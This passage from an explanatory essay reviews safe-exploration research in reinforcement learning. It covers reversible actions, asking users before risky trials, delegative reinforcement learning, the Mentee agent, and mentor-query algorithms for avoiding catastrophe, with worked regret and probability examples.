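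Cohen and colleagues also describe, in a survey of safe-exploration methods, some that allow experiments but take only actions from which the system can probably return to its present state. For example, an assistant could show the user a draft in an unfamiliar style before sending anything, or move files to an archive before deleting them. These methods must reliably predict which actions can be undone, and they don't help when every informative action is irreversible.

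### Getting the information without the trial

Asking is the only policy in the table that loses nothing in either case, since a perfect answer gives the information without exposing the user to a bad B. When users never left, a question added only about 2.2 over a hundred rounds compared with the best schedule of trials. If ℓ is 40 per cent or more, the alternative is to pick A forever, so the question adds 12. Questions become more valuable as trials become more dangerous, as long as the user knows the answer and doesn't leave because of the question.

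An algorithm can also leave some risky decisions to an external advisor. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proves a regret bound for such an algorithm that holds even when there are traps, meaning mistakes that cannot be undone. The algorithm is a modified version of Thompson sampling with a procedure for deciding when to delegate. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the advisor must always have some chance of choosing the best action, and the algorithm takes an action in a given state only after it has seen the advisor take it there. This prevents the algorithm from discovering a trap by itself, but also from discovering anything the advisor would never do. The proof covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer has to adjust the algorithm's settings to how much weight future rewards get.

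Cohen and colleagues' own agent, Mentee, defers to a mentor instead of exploring. It defers more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. The mentor must be safe but needn't be an expert. In a small simulated environment with irreversible outcomes and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. However, its performance guarantee also holds only in the long run, so it doesn't bound the harm Mentee could do early on by choosing its own actions when it isn't deferring.

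Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, also change the objective. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the goal is to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. An average would hide this kind of risk, because an assistant that is safe with probability 0.999 in every round has a nearly perfect average but only about a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting through a thousand rounds.

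"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in general, any algorithm either keeps querying its mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn in the standard setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. For that case, the paper gives an algorithm whose regret and rate of queries both approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

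Like the other limits, this one does not show how much is lost early on. A query rate can approach zero while the number of queries keeps rising. For example, an assistant that asked √T questions in T rounds would ask 10 in the first hundred rounds and 100 in the first ten thousand. The result also depends on a mentor who knows which actions are safe. A user who has never tried B may not know whether they would like it, but they may well know that they don't want their archive erased.
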